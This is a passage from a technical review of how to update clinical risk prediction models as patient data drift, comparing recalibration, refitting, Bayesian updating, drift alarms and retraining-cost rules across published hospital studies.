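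Abrupt change is the most serious omission. If a new treatment changes a weight overnight, the window should reach back only to that day, and at first it will contain almost no patients. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* (Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 papers on updating methods and found conflicting approaches to sudden changes. One discounted old data faster after the change, and another used a window to dampen the change. The pattern of drift can also change. If the random steps become larger, for example, a window tuned to the old pattern is no longer the best, and Lanzillotta and colleagues recommend adapting it.

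In practice, nobody knows q. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a method for choosing the window from the data alone, without assuming a random walk. With high probability, the method's error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. But that factor can be large, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful for a hospital with 60 deaths a quarter.

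### Too little data, too many parameters, or too often

Warnings against "excessive" retraining, like the one from Guan and colleagues, can refer to any of these faults, which have different remedies. In the lung study, refitting did damage because it estimated too many parameters from too little data. Correcting either problem repaired most of the damage. Extending the window to eight quarters raised the slope from 0.021 to 0.761, while keeping the single quarter and adjusting only the intercept gave 0.758.

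The intercept needs so little data because its estimate has low variance, about 0.02 with 456 patients and 60 deaths. The estimated weight of a feature that only 10 patients have, at a 20% risk of death, has a variance of about 0.6, which is 30 times as large. Under the window model, if the intercept and this weight drifted equally fast, the best window for the weight would be more than five times as long.

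A large number of patients doesn't guarantee enough data to estimate every weight. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated a new treatment given first to the oldest patients and to those with a particular chronic illness. About 3,000 new patients arrived each quarter, but in the first quarter after the treatment appeared, a refit was possible in only 5% of the simulated datasets because too few people had the necessary combination of illness, treatment and outcome. Two quarters later, it was still possible in only 32%.

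Updating a model often is not harmful if each update has enough data. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, tested ten retraining schedules on 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Their model predicts on arrival whether a child will be admitted, and the hospital can add up these risks to forecast how many beds it will need. The forecast was wrong by an average of 2.6 beds a day with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 with none. About 38 children were admitted each day, so there were more admissions in a week than deaths in a year of American lung transplants. The hospital also found out quickly whether each child was admitted.

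Updating more often doesn't always help, either. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), members of the same group retrained a similar model for another Perth hospital on all the data collected since 2016. Quarterly and half-yearly retraining did not differ significantly. Both cut the average bed error from 7.4 to between 4 and 4.5, but the error still grew over the six years. The researchers suggest that recent shifts were underrepresented among so many older visits, which is how an overly long training window makes a model slow to adapt.

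Frequent refitting makes a model worse when there is no drift to correct. In Tanner's simulations without drift, updated models were slightly less well calibrated than the original because each update replaced good estimates with noisier ones. Neural networks that continue training from their previous weights can also forget what they learned from earlier data.

Frequent updating also does harm when the latest period is a poor guide to the next. Tanner and colleagues applied quarterly updates to a model of death from COVID-19, using the records of a million British adults. Recalibrating it to August–October 2020, when few people were dying, gave a calibration intercept of 3.16 the following winter, or about 24 times as many deaths as predicted. The original first-wave model, never updated, was wrong by a factor of less than two. Sampling noise can't account for this, because the Brier scores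 imply roughly 30 deaths in August–October, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 40%. The refitted model predicted the winter's overall death rate almost exactly, probably because refitting had added local infection rates as a feature, so its predictions could rise with the epidemic between updates.

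## Choosing how much of the model to change

A small update may leave errors uncorrected, and a large one may replace good weights with ones fitted to noise, as quarterly refitting did in the lung transplant study. The right size depends on what has changed and how many recent patients are available to learn from.

### From a new intercept to new features

In these formulas, p is the old model's predicted risk, p′ is the updated risk, and logit p is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The x's are the model's k features. The team estimates the values of the other letters from recent patients' data.

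| Update | Formula | Parameters to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | logit p′ = a + logit p | 1 |
| New intercept and slope | logit p′ = a + b × logit p | 2 |
| Partial revision | logit p′ = a + b × logit p + c × x₁ | 3 or more |
| Full refit | logit p′ = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ | k + 1 |
| Added feature z | logit p′ = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + d × z | k + 2 or more |

A new intercept corrects risks that are too high or too low for everyone. Suppose the death rate falls from 17.8% to 13.3%, about as much as in the lung transplant study. The log odds of death fall from −1.53 to −1.87, so a is about −0.34, which multiplies every patient's odds by 0.71. A predicted risk of 30% becomes about 23%, and 10% becomes 7%.

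This shortcut assumes that the mix of patients explains none of the fall. Statistical software instead finds the value of a that makes the average predicted risk equal the observed rate, and the two values can differ widely. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction models* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) tested a model of death after brain injury. About 24% of its original patients had died, against 34% of the 822 new ones. The shortcut would add 0.49 to the log odds, but the correct adjustment was −0.01, because the new patients' features already accounted for their higher death rate. The paper also tested a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent (unlikely to cause harm). The share of indolent cancers was 20% in the original clinics and 49% in a screening programme. The shortcut would add 1.35, but the correct adjustment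 was 2.58.

A new slope corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. The brain injury model needed a slope of 1.25, which turned a predicted risk of 10% into 7% and one of 80% into 87%.

Neither kind of recalibration can change the order in which a model ranks patients, as long as b is positive. In the earlier example, a new treatment cut the true weight on lactate from 0.5 to 0.3. The old formula gives a 60-year-old with a lactate of 4 a risk of 17%, and a 90-year-old with a lactate of 1 a risk of 13%. Their real risks are now 8% and 11%. Recalibration can lower both predictions, but it will always give the younger patient the higher risk.

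If the team knows which weight has changed, partial revision can correct it with one extra parameter (c = −0.2 for lactate). Searching the data for the changed weight is riskier, because when there are many features, chance alone will often make one weight appear to have changed. A full refit avoids the search by re-estimating every weight, but it needs far more data.

None of these updates can use a treatment or test that the old model has no feature for. Adding a feature is hard at first because few patients have a recorded value for it. Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, found that re-estimating all the old weights while estimating the new one led to overfitting. Pooling the old and new patients and filling in the missing values with statistical estimates worked well in all their scenarios. Pooling requires the original patient records,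 which a hospital using someone else's model may not have.

### How much data recalibration needs

For N patients with an outcome rate of r, the standard errors of the intercept and slope are roughly:

SE(a) ≈ 1/√(N × r × (1 − r))

SE(b) ≈ SE(a)/s

Here s is the standard deviation of the predicted log odds, which is larger when a model separates patients well. With 456 patients (one quarter of American lung transplants) and a death rate of 13.3%, SE(a) is 0.14. An estimated shift of −0.34 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.61 to −0.07. That would be enough to show that risk has fallen, but not to estimate the size of the fall precisely.

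The precision of the slope estimate depends heavily on the model's AUROC. An AUROC of 0.60, as in the lung study, implies an s of about 0.36 and a standard error of 0.38, so a true slope of 1 could easily be estimated as 0.5 or 1.5. With an AUROC of 0.84, like the brain injury model's, the standard error would be about 0.1. The larger error may be why estimating a slope as well as an intercept brought no clear benefit in the lung study.

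### The closed testing procedure

A team can't choose an update by asking which one fits the recent patients best, because a full refit always fits them at least as well as a recalibration. Vergouwe and colleagues therefore ask whether the refit's advantage is larger than chance would produce. They use the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable two models make the recorded outcomes. For a model with k weights, the procedure has three steps:

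1. Compare a full refit with the original model, allowing for k + 1 extra parameters. If the difference is not significant, keep the original and stop.
2. Compare the refit with a new intercept, allowing for k extra parameters. If the difference is not significant, change only the intercept and stop.
3. Compare the refit with a new intercept and slope, allowing for k − 1 extra parameters. If the difference is not significant, recalibrate. Otherwise, refit.

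This order keeps the chance of a needless update near the chosen 5%. In simulations where nothing had changed, the chance was 7–8% with five events per weight and 5–6% with twenty.

The prostate model had seven weights, and the new data came from 278 men. In the first step, the test statistic was 326, far above the threshold of 15.5. In the second step it was 7.3, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large 40% of the time. The procedure therefore changed only the intercept. A full refit would have reversed the sign of one weight and moved another from −0.05 to −1.74. The refitted model's expected calibration slope in future patients was 0.86, and its AUROC was no better.

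With more data, the procedure may lead to a refit that achieves little. Vergouwe and colleagues also tested a model of serious bacterial infection in feverish children on 2,019 new patients at the same hospital. The model was already well calibrated, with an intercept of −0.18 and a slope of 0.96. The tests at all three steps were significant, so the procedure led to a refit. This raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.77, and the refitted model had an expected slope of 0.94.

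The procedure can also miss a simple change, because the first step tests all the parameters at once. With 15 parameters, the statistic must exceed 25, whereas the threshold for testing the intercept alone is 3.8. If deaths fell from 17.8% to 13.3% among 456 patients, the statistic would average about 21, compared with 15 when nothing has changed. The procedure would therefore usually keep the old model, even though its intercept was wrong.

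The lung transplant study had both problems. When Schnellinger and colleagues applied closed testing to one quarter of data at a time, it kept the existing model in 12 of 24 quarters and refitted it in five. Those five refits, on about 60 deaths each, probably explain closed testing's very low calibration slope. Vergouwe and colleagues advise shrinking the weights after a refit, since a test result that favors refitting doesn't guarantee that the sample is large enough.

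### A test for any type of model

Closed testing relies on counting parameters, which makes little sense for a random forest. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) used a test that needs only predictions and outcomes. It relies on bootstrapping, the repeated redrawing of patients from one dataset:

1. Draw patients at random from the recent data, allowing repeats, and fit every candidate update to them.
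2. Score each update on the patients left out of the draw.
3. Repeat this many times to estimate each update's accuracy and the uncertainty around it.
4. Choose the simplest update that is not significantly less accurate than the best one.

In the group's simulations, the test usually recommended no update when nothing had changed, a new intercept when only the outcome rate had changed, and a refit when the links between features and outcomes had changed. When only the mix of patients had changed, it recommended no update or a modest recalibration. The recommended updates were calibrated about as well as more complex ones, or better.

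The results were less clear for two models built on admissions to veterans' hospitals. When the update sets were small, the test selected simpler updates than later performance seemed to justify. With too few patients, a significance test can miss a real advantage of a more complex update, and this test then defaults to the simpler one.

Davis and colleagues then compared test-guided updating with annual refitting and with never updating, for two kinds of logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. Test-guided updating mostly meant occasional recalibration, and it produced better-calibrated predictions than either alternative. The four types of model needed updates of different sizes at different times. The advantage was in calibration, but the main strength of refitting over recalibration is that it can improve how well a model ranks patients by risk.

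*Emerging algorithmic bias* applied the test to its three random forests for surgical outcomes. The only options were no update, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a flexible recalibration, which can bend the relation between old and new risks instead of just shifting and stretching it. All 12 updates over ten years were recalibrations, but this doesn't show that refitting was unnecessary, because the researchers had not included it as an option.

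Recalibration works for any type of model because its only input is the model's predicted log odds, as teaching slides from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) show. But a random forest has no single weight for lactate, so a team can't partially revise it in the sense used above.

There is little research on updating AI-based clinical prediction models. *Updating methods for artificial intelligence–based clinical prediction models* (Meijerink and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 78 articles published up to August 2022, excluding those on regression models. Neural networks featured in 94% of the articles. About half adapted a network trained for broad tasks to a specialized clinical task, so many of the methods address a different problem from keeping a deployed model current.

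### Bayesian updating

The tests above are used to choose between separate options, while Bayesian updating allows any degree of change between keeping the old weights and replacing them. The old model supplies the prior, which describes each weight's probable value and how uncertain that value is. Data from new patients then shift the weights, with larger shifts where the prior is uncertain or the new evidence is strong.

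A forgetting factor, ξ, controls the strength of the prior. In the version that Tanner and colleagues used in their study of survival models, each weight's old variance V becomes V/ξ before the update. If the new patients alone give an estimate with variance v, the updated weight is approximately:

new weight = (ξ × old weight/V + new estimate/v) / (ξ/V + 1/v)

Suppose the old weight on lactate is 0.5 with a variance of 0.004, and data from this quarter's patients give an estimate of 0.3 with a variance of 0.04. With ξ = 0.9, the weight moves only to 0.48. If the hospital had ten times as many new patients, the variance of the new estimate would be 0.004 and the weight would move to 0.39. Setting ξ to 1 keeps the old evidence at full strength, while setting it near 0 is almost the same as refitting the model on the new patients alone.

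With a forgetting factor ξ, evidence from k periods ago keeps a fraction ξᵏ of its original strength. These fractions add up to 1/(1 − ξ), so the model uses the equivalent of 10 periods of data when ξ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A forgetting factor makes the same trade-off as a window, but data from old patients lose influence gradually. It also works well when some features have more data than others. The weight of a common feature can change quickly, while that of a rare one stays near its old value until enough evidence accumulates.

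Tanner and colleagues carried the weights forward in this way but let the model relearn the overall level of risk each quarter. This form of Bayesian updating did best when a new treatment appeared and data were scarce. In the simulation where refitting was often impossible, calibration intercepts after the treatment arrived were between −0.04 and 0.02 with Bayesian updating, between −0.18 and −0.55 with recalibration, and between −0.45 and −0.85 with refitting. Changing ξ from 0.50 to 0.99 made little difference, perhaps because there were only four updates.

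Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision*, use the Bayesian approach to correct an existing model of any type. Their first method, BLR, starts by assuming that the model needs no correction (a = 0 and b = 1) and adjusts these parameters as outcomes arrive. It can also revise the weights of individual features. BLR assumes that one correction is right for the whole period, so it adapts more slowly as evidence builds up. The second method, MarBLR, allows the right correction to change from time to time.

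The researchers proved that the average loss, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, can't be much worse than that of either the locked model or the best correction chosen with hindsight. In a study of chronic lung disease, both methods combined the original model with one that the researchers kept refitting, and the AUROC was about 0.92, compared with 0.904 for the locked model. The guarantees cover averages over time and over all patients, so they don't rule out a bad month or poor predictions for a small group.

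### How often recalibration is enough

Researchers often recommend recalibration as the default. Tanner and colleagues cite four publications in which recalibration did as well as refitting or better, particularly when the links between features and outcomes were stable. One of these is *Updating methods improved the performance of a clinical prediction model in new patients* (Janssen, Moons and colleagues, 2008). In *Simple dichotomous updating methods improved the validity of polytomous prediction models*, van Hoorde, Vergouwe and colleagues (2013) also preferred recalibration for models with more than two possible outcomes. They found redevelopment unstable, but considered larger updates sensible with more data. These results support recalibration when the weights are still roughly right or the new sample is small, but they don't show that it usually suffices.

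The COVID-19 pandemic was a test of the default when almost everything was changing. Tanner and colleagues updated their model, which predicts the risk of catching and dying from the disease, after each period and tested it on the next. These are the calibration intercepts, where 0 is ideal.

| Tested on | New intercept | Refit | Bayesian | No update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2020 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −2.12 |
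| November 2020–January 2021 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| February–April 2021 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 | −0.49 |

Bayesian updating had the best intercept in the first two periods and the worst in the third. After its first update, the model also ranked patients poorly, with a C-index (the equivalent of AUROC for survival times) of 0.76, against at least 0.92 for the other methods. The researchers had taken the prior from a model that made different assumptions about how risk changes over time, so its weights did not transfer well. Only the refitted and Bayesian models used local infection rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the updating method.

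Cystic fibrosis changes more slowly, although new treatments have greatly improved survival. *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline* (Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh, 2024) used British registry data on 9,933 people to compare two ways of maintaining a five-year survival model. The proactive system tried Bayesian updates every year with four forgetting factors. It accepted an update only if it improved at least one performance measure and did not appreciably worsen the others. The reactive system recalibrated or refitted the model only when performance crossed a set limit or a new feature became available.

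The paper credits the proactive system with raising the C-index by 0.08 over the whole period. That figure is the difference between the locked model's score on the first patients (0.84) and the updated model's score on the last ones (0.92). The locked model scored 0.91 on those last patients, 0.01 less than the updated model.

The calibration results also need care, because Tanner and colleagues mostly judged each update on patients from the same year as its training data. A stricter test applies each year's model to the following year's data. In that test, from the third year on, the proactive system's calibration intercept was off by 0.12 on average, no better than the locked model's. The reactive system's intercept was off by 0.05, compared with 0.15 for its own locked model. The reactive system updated its model in only six of the ten years, and three of those updates were full refits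 to add new features.

The two systems differed in both methods and timing, so the gap does not show that refitting beats Bayesian updating. Even the stricter test overstates how well both would perform in practice, because a hospital would have to wait five years for each group's outcomes. But recalibration clearly could not have incorporated the new features.

### When recalibration cannot help

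Recalibration fails when the model ranks patients in the wrong order, as in the lactate example. It also has no effect when only the ranking matters, as with the VA score.

A new treatment that only some patients receive causes a similar problem. A new intercept can correct the average risk, but predictions will then be too low for untreated patients and too high for treated ones. In one of Tanner's simulations of a treatment rollout, recalibration left the C-index at 0.72 in the last quarter, the same as no update, while refitting and Bayesian updating reached 0.76.

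Sometimes a team changes too little of the model. *Against reflexive recalibration* (2024) describes two dementia models that underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones even after researchers had refitted the intercept. Correcting that pattern requires a lower slope. If a model is accurate for some ranges of risk and inaccurate for others in no regular pattern, changing the slope may not be enough either. Researchers may then have to re-estimate the effects of individual features, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023).

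The fault may also lie outside the model. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes a model of heart and metabolic disease that predicted too many cases in an Australian study. The study defined cardiovascular disease differently from the model's original data. A new intercept would make the predicted and observed totals agree, but the model would still have learned to predict a different set of diseases. The team should first decide which definition doctors need, then use it in the training data, the tests and the clinic.

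## Deciding when to update and which patients to learn from

A team can update a model on fixed dates or wait for an alarm that signals drift. A schedule is simpler because nobody has to decide what counts as drift and staff can plan tests of each new version, but drift can start at any time between updates.

Williams and colleagues compared ten retraining schedules at the children's hospital in Perth and found that error did not rise steadily with the interval. The bed forecast was off by 3.7 beds a day when the model was retrained every three months, 3.5 every six months, 4.1 every year and 3.9 every two years. This is probably because some schedules happened to include an update soon after January 2022, when COVID-19 spread in Western Australia and drift increased sharply. Monthly retraining was the least frequent schedule that was not significantly worse than weekly retraining.

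Retraining the Perth model took about five minutes of computing, but few hospitals could test a new version every month. Needless updates can also do harm, as they did in the drift-free simulations by Tanner and colleagues. Timing matters most for teams that refit their models. In the lung transplant study, Schnellinger and colleagues found that recalibration was the least sensitive to the choice of interval and window.

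### An alarm that compares predictions with outcomes

In 2020, Davis's group introduced a detector that monitors a model's calibration. The group later used it in *Emerging algorithmic bias* to decide when to recalibrate three models of surgical outcomes. The detector keeps a running estimate of the real risk, p′, behind each predicted risk, p:

logit p′ = a + b × logit p

This is the formula for recalibrating the intercept and slope, but here a and b move a little after every outcome. In the basic version of this method, each patient's outcome y (1 for death, 0 for survival) changes them as follows:

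new a = a + η × (y − p′)

new b = b + η × (y − p′) × logit p

The step size, η, is a small number. If a is 0 and b is 1, each death among patients with a predicted risk of 20% raises a by 0.8η, and each survival lowers it by 0.2η. If 20% of these patients die, the steps cancel out on average. If only 10% die, a falls by an average of 0.1η per patient, and the estimated risks start to fall too. Large steps would follow noise and small ones would lag behind real changes, so the detector keeps adjusting the step size.

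The second part of the detector is an algorithm called adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, which stores the recent gaps between predicted risks and estimated real risks in order of time. *One or two things we know about concept drift*, a survey of detection methods, explains that ADWIN tries every way of splitting this series into an older and a newer part, and finds the split with the largest difference between the two averages, after allowing for noise. If the difference is too large to be chance, ADWIN raises an alarm and uses the split as the estimated start of the drift. For example, if the gaps average 1 percentage point for 3,000 patients and 4 points for the next 800, the best split will be close to patient 3,000. Davis's version raises an alarm only when the newer gaps are larger, because an improvement in calibration needs no correction.

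ADWIN then discards the older part, and the team updates the model on the patients who remain. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after an abrupt change, unlike the fixed-length window derived earlier for steady random drift. In the group's simulations, the remaining patients came mostly from after the drift had begun. Such a window may be too small for a refit, but the surgical study used it only for recalibration. A team also has to decide how sensitive the alarm should be. *Driftage*, a software framework for detecting drift, tunes this sensitivity separately for each data stream.

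The surgical study applied the detector to all patients together. Women had only 9% of the operations, so the model's calibration could worsen for them without much effect on the overall figures. The resulting updates narrowed some performance gaps between men and women or between Black and White patients, and widened others.

### An alarm that needs only predictions

Davis's detector can't use a patient's prediction until the outcome is known, which took up to 30 days in the surgical study. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested an alarm without this delay at seven hospitals in Toronto. The alarm compares the model's predictions for patients from the last 14 days with its predictions for a reference group of earlier patients. Comparing predictions is much simpler than comparing all 91 features.

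The alarm uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

The similarity of two patients is close to 1 if their predicted risks are nearly equal and close to 0 if the risks are far apart. When both groups come from the same population, patients resemble the other group as much as their own, so the result is near 0. A common way to get a p-value is to repeatedly shuffle all the patients into two random groups and count how often those groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

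This alarm misses concept drift that leaves the patients' features unchanged, because the predictions depend only on those features. For example, a new treatment might make high lactate less deadly. The alarm may also sound for covariate drift that leaves the model accurate, as when a hospital opens a geriatric ward.

### The price of false, missed and late alarms

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends monitoring medical models with control charts, which factories have long used to detect production faults. A control chart plots a summary such as the average prediction error over time, with limits that mark its normal range. Tightening the limits detects real changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

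Suppose a hospital's death rate falls from 10% to 8%. A single test with a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 1,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Cutting that risk to 1% raises the number to about 2,500. At 100 admissions a week, the stricter test takes 25 weeks instead of 17. Both tests take another month if the outcome is death within 30 days.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. The Toronto simulation covered 550 days, so one test a day at a p-value threshold of 0.01 would produce five or six false alarms on average even if nothing changed. These would tend to cluster because consecutive tests share most of their patients. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to about 0.00002. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026) compared several detectors under continuous monitoring and found that this correction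 reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real drift.

A false alarm does little harm if it only leads someone to look at the data, but it does more if it triggers an automatic refit on a small sample. A missed alarm can be worse than either. By 2024, the Perth model that was never retrained was off by 10.6 beds a day, compared with 1.8 for the one retrained weekly.

Feng and colleagues advise hospitals to look for the cause of an alarm before choosing a correction. Even a real drop in performance may only mean that the new patients are harder to predict, in which case an update may not help. A hospital could use both kinds of alarm, investigating early when predictions change and later using the outcomes to judge whether the model needs correcting.

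### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues used the records of 143,049 adults admitted to general medical wards between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network predicted whether each patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. The researchers trained it on data up to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020.

The alarm did not always respond to the changes one might expect. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, the alarm found no shift. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ran two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). These shifts worsened performance in some patient groups. After the change in BNP testing, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The alarm found no overall shift for the COVID-19 pandemic,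 only a temporary one in April 2020, during the first wave.

The researchers then simulated updates from March 2019 to August 2020. They compared three strategies:

- updating on a fixed schedule, every 7 to 60 days
- updating after an alarm, using the latest 7 to 270 days of data
- updating after an alarm, using all the data collected so far

Updates triggered by an alarm did better than scheduled ones. The best settings were an interval of 120 days, the previous 60 days of data, a p-value threshold of 0.01 and 1,000 hospital stays in each test. The article doesn't specify how the interval and the alarm combine, but the 120 days were presumably the minimum time between triggered updates, since the fixed schedules only went up to 60 days. The model would then update only after an alarm, and repeated alarms wouldn't cause updates in quick succession. A minimum interval would make the comparison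 with fixed schedules less clear, because part of the advantage could come from updating less often.

Williams and colleagues suggest the opposite combination for Perth, with monthly retraining and extra updates whenever the bed error exceeds a limit. That suits a hospital where updates need few resources and plentiful data make them safe, while Toronto's version suits one where each update carries more risk.

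Longer training made the Toronto model worse, which the researchers attribute to catastrophic forgetting and overfitting. "Longer" probably means more passes through the same data, since they tested the number of passes separately from the length of the window. A network trained repeatedly on the same 60 days of patients can fit their peculiarities and lose what it learned from the previous nine years.

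Updating on all recent patients worked better than updating only on those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly, or only on those it had predicted would die. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model further on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals, and its performance at academic hospitals consistently fell. This loss of retention came from a difference between hospitals rather than a change over time. Training on all seven hospitals together raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both types of hospital.

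### The reported gain of 0.44

Subasri and colleagues report that triggered updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model scored at most 0.56, and only if the updated model's predictions were perfect. If the updated model scored 0.87, the highest figure given for any group of diagnoses, the locked model scored 0.43, which is worse than random ranking.

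The article's other results make such a collapse hard to believe. In the test data, which included the first six months of the pandemic, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 across the main groups of diagnoses. A misplaced decimal point would explain the reported gain of 0.44, since 0.044 would be plausible, but this is only a guess. The 0.44 figure is not a reliable estimate of what updating can achieve.

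The best settings are also uncertain. The researchers appear to have chosen them on the same 18 months for which they report the gain, because the article describes no separate period for tuning. Picking the best of many settings favours those that did well by chance. If 20 equally good settings had measured gains that varied independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner would look almost 0.04 better than it was. Updating every 120 days also allowed at most five updates, too few to show that 120 days is better than, say, 90. The researchers say that other hospitals would need to find their own settings.

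### A COVID-19 calculator that updated itself

Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, used an alarm based on outcomes. Their calculator predicted whether patients hospitalized with COVID-19 at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, would survive for 28 days. In the early data used to build and first test it, 77% of patients survived, compared with 89% of the 25,677 patients who came later.

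The locked calculator still ranked these later patients almost as well (an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.772 in the first test), but its predicted risks differed from observed rates by an average of 11.9 percentage points. This average gap is called the integrated calibration index. After every 500 new patients, the system calculated the index for the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the index was above 0.03 (3 percentage points).

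With these updates, the index for the later patients fell from 0.119 to between 0.014 and 0.021, depending on the type of update. Refitting gave 0.014 and recalibrating the intercept and slope gave 0.016. The researchers chose recalibration because it needs fewer patients. They also tried a Bayesian version of one model that updated at every step, whether or not the index had passed the limit. Its index was 0.024, compared with 0.015 for the same model recalibrated when the alarm went off. The extra updates brought no benefit, although the two versions also differed in method.

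The large window protects against false alarms. With 2,000 patients and a death rate of 11%, chance alone would almost never move the overall death rate 3 percentage points away from the prediction. With 200 patients, it would in about one check in six.

But a large window detects changes slowly. Suppose a new variant of the virus suddenly makes every prediction wrong by 10 points. The first 500 patients after the change make up only a quarter of the window, so the average gap is about 2.5 points, below the limit. The alarm sounds only once 1,000 new patients have been followed for 28 days. Half the window then still dates from before the change, so recalibrating on all of it would correct only about half the error. ADWIN's shrinking window is designed to avoid this problem.

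### Weighing the cost of retraining

An alarm can show that a model has drifted, but not whether the improvement would be worth the cost of an update. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up both costs over a planning period:

total cost = c × number of retrainings + e × N × sum of the error rates in each period

Here c is the cost of one retraining, e is the cost of one wrong prediction, and N is the number of predictions per period. The decision depends only on the ratio α = c/(eN).

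In a simple case, the error rate rises by L in each period after a retraining. The average cost per period of retraining every g periods is then α/g + L(g − 1)/2, in units of eN. This is lowest when g = √(2α/L). For example, if a hospital makes 1,000 predictions a month, a retraining costs as much as 90 wrong predictions, and the error rate rises by half a percentage point a month, then α is 0.09, L is 0.005 and the best interval is six months. If extra testing makes each retraining four times as expensive, the best interval doubles to a year.

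Real decay is less regular, but Regol and colleagues prove a more general limit. If using one more period of data never changes the error rate by more than L, the best schedule over T periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. If the hospital will replace the model in five months, the same invented numbers give a limit of 5 − 4.2 = 0.8. This is less than one, so the hospital should not retrain the model.

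For other cases, their method forecasts the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained, based on how earlier versions performed as they aged and how much the data have shifted. Each forecast is a range of possible values. The rule compares the total cost of retraining now with that of waiting, using the 95th percentile of each so that teams prepare for a bad outcome rather than an average one. It recommends retraining if that cost is lower.

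These are the results for data on electricity prices, with the average number of retrainings in brackets:

| Method | Total cost if retraining is cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost if retraining is expensive (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarm | 2.47 (1.0) | 3.27 (1.0) |
| Cost-based rule | 2.24 (2.5) | 2.69 (0.1) |
| Perfect foresight | 1.93 (5.6) | 2.68 (0) |

The alarm triggered the same number of retrainings whether the cost of retraining was low or high, which was too few at the low cost and too many at the high one. The cost-based rule had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and an older cost-based method did slightly better on the seventh, a dataset on flight delays.

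None of the datasets was medical, and the experiments counted every error equally. A hospital would have to weight a missed death more heavily than a needless warning, and include testing and approval in the cost of retraining. It would also need a record of how earlier versions performed over time, which it could create by training models on data from past years and testing each on the years that followed.

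### Training a model to withstand future drift

A model that decays more slowly needs fewer updates. ADAPT, described earlier (Xiong and colleagues), trains a model to perform well across a range of possible futures, each a mixture of past and current models. Suppose the weight on lactate was 0.5 in the past and is 0.3 today, and any weight from 0.3 to 0.4 still predicts current patients acceptably. If the loss grows with the squared error in the weight, the safest choice within that range is 0.35. If the true weight then rises back to 0.4, the error is 0.05, compared with 0.10 for a model fitted only to today's patients. But if the true weight falls to 0.2, choosing 0.35 gives an error of 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the model fitted to today's patients.

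The researchers tested ADAPT on predicting suicide attempts within a year, using records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. When they trained and tested models on the same year, ADAPT averaged an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.800 for a model trained on all years so far and 0.763 for one trained on that year alone. Much of ADAPT's benefit therefore came from using older data to reduce noise, even before any drift.

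ADAPT models also aged more slowly. The researchers measured aging as the share of a new model's advantage over chance (its AUROC minus 0.5) that an older model had lost. After eight years, ADAPT had lost 7.7%, the models trained on all years so far had lost 12.1%, and the single-year models had lost more than 17%. Applied to the average AUROCs above, these losses would lower ADAPT from 0.815 to about 0.79 and a single-year model from 0.763 to about 0.72. A more cautious method, which guards against every past pattern without checking whether it still fits current patients, lost only 5.2%, but it started at 0.730, so its AUROC after eight years was lower than ADAPT's.

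ADAPT needs only the weights of the earlier models, so a hospital can use it without access to old patient records. The ranking also held when the researchers applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. After two years, ADAPT had lost 2.6% of its advantage over chance, while the single-year models had lost 11.5% of theirs.

All these results concern discrimination, but calibration failed first in many of the locked models described earlier. The training data also included every patient who attempted suicide but only 20 others for each of them, so the raw predicted risks would be far too high for ordinary patients. A hospital that used ADAPT might be able to refit its model less often, but it would still have to collect outcomes and recalibrate the risks.

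## How neural networks forget, and methods that protect earlier knowledge

Refitting a logistic regression starts from scratch, so the choice of data window determines which earlier patients influence the model. Teams often update a neural network by continuing to train its existing weights on new data, which takes less computing and fewer patients than starting again. But if the new data leave out some of the earlier kinds of patients, the network can lose its ability to handle them, as happened at academic hospitals after the Toronto mortality model trained on community patients.

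### How new training overwrites old abilities

Training scores a network's errors with a loss and repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − η × slope of the loss

During an update, the loss is computed only on new patients, so training makes changes that improve predictions for them even if those changes double the errors on earlier patients.

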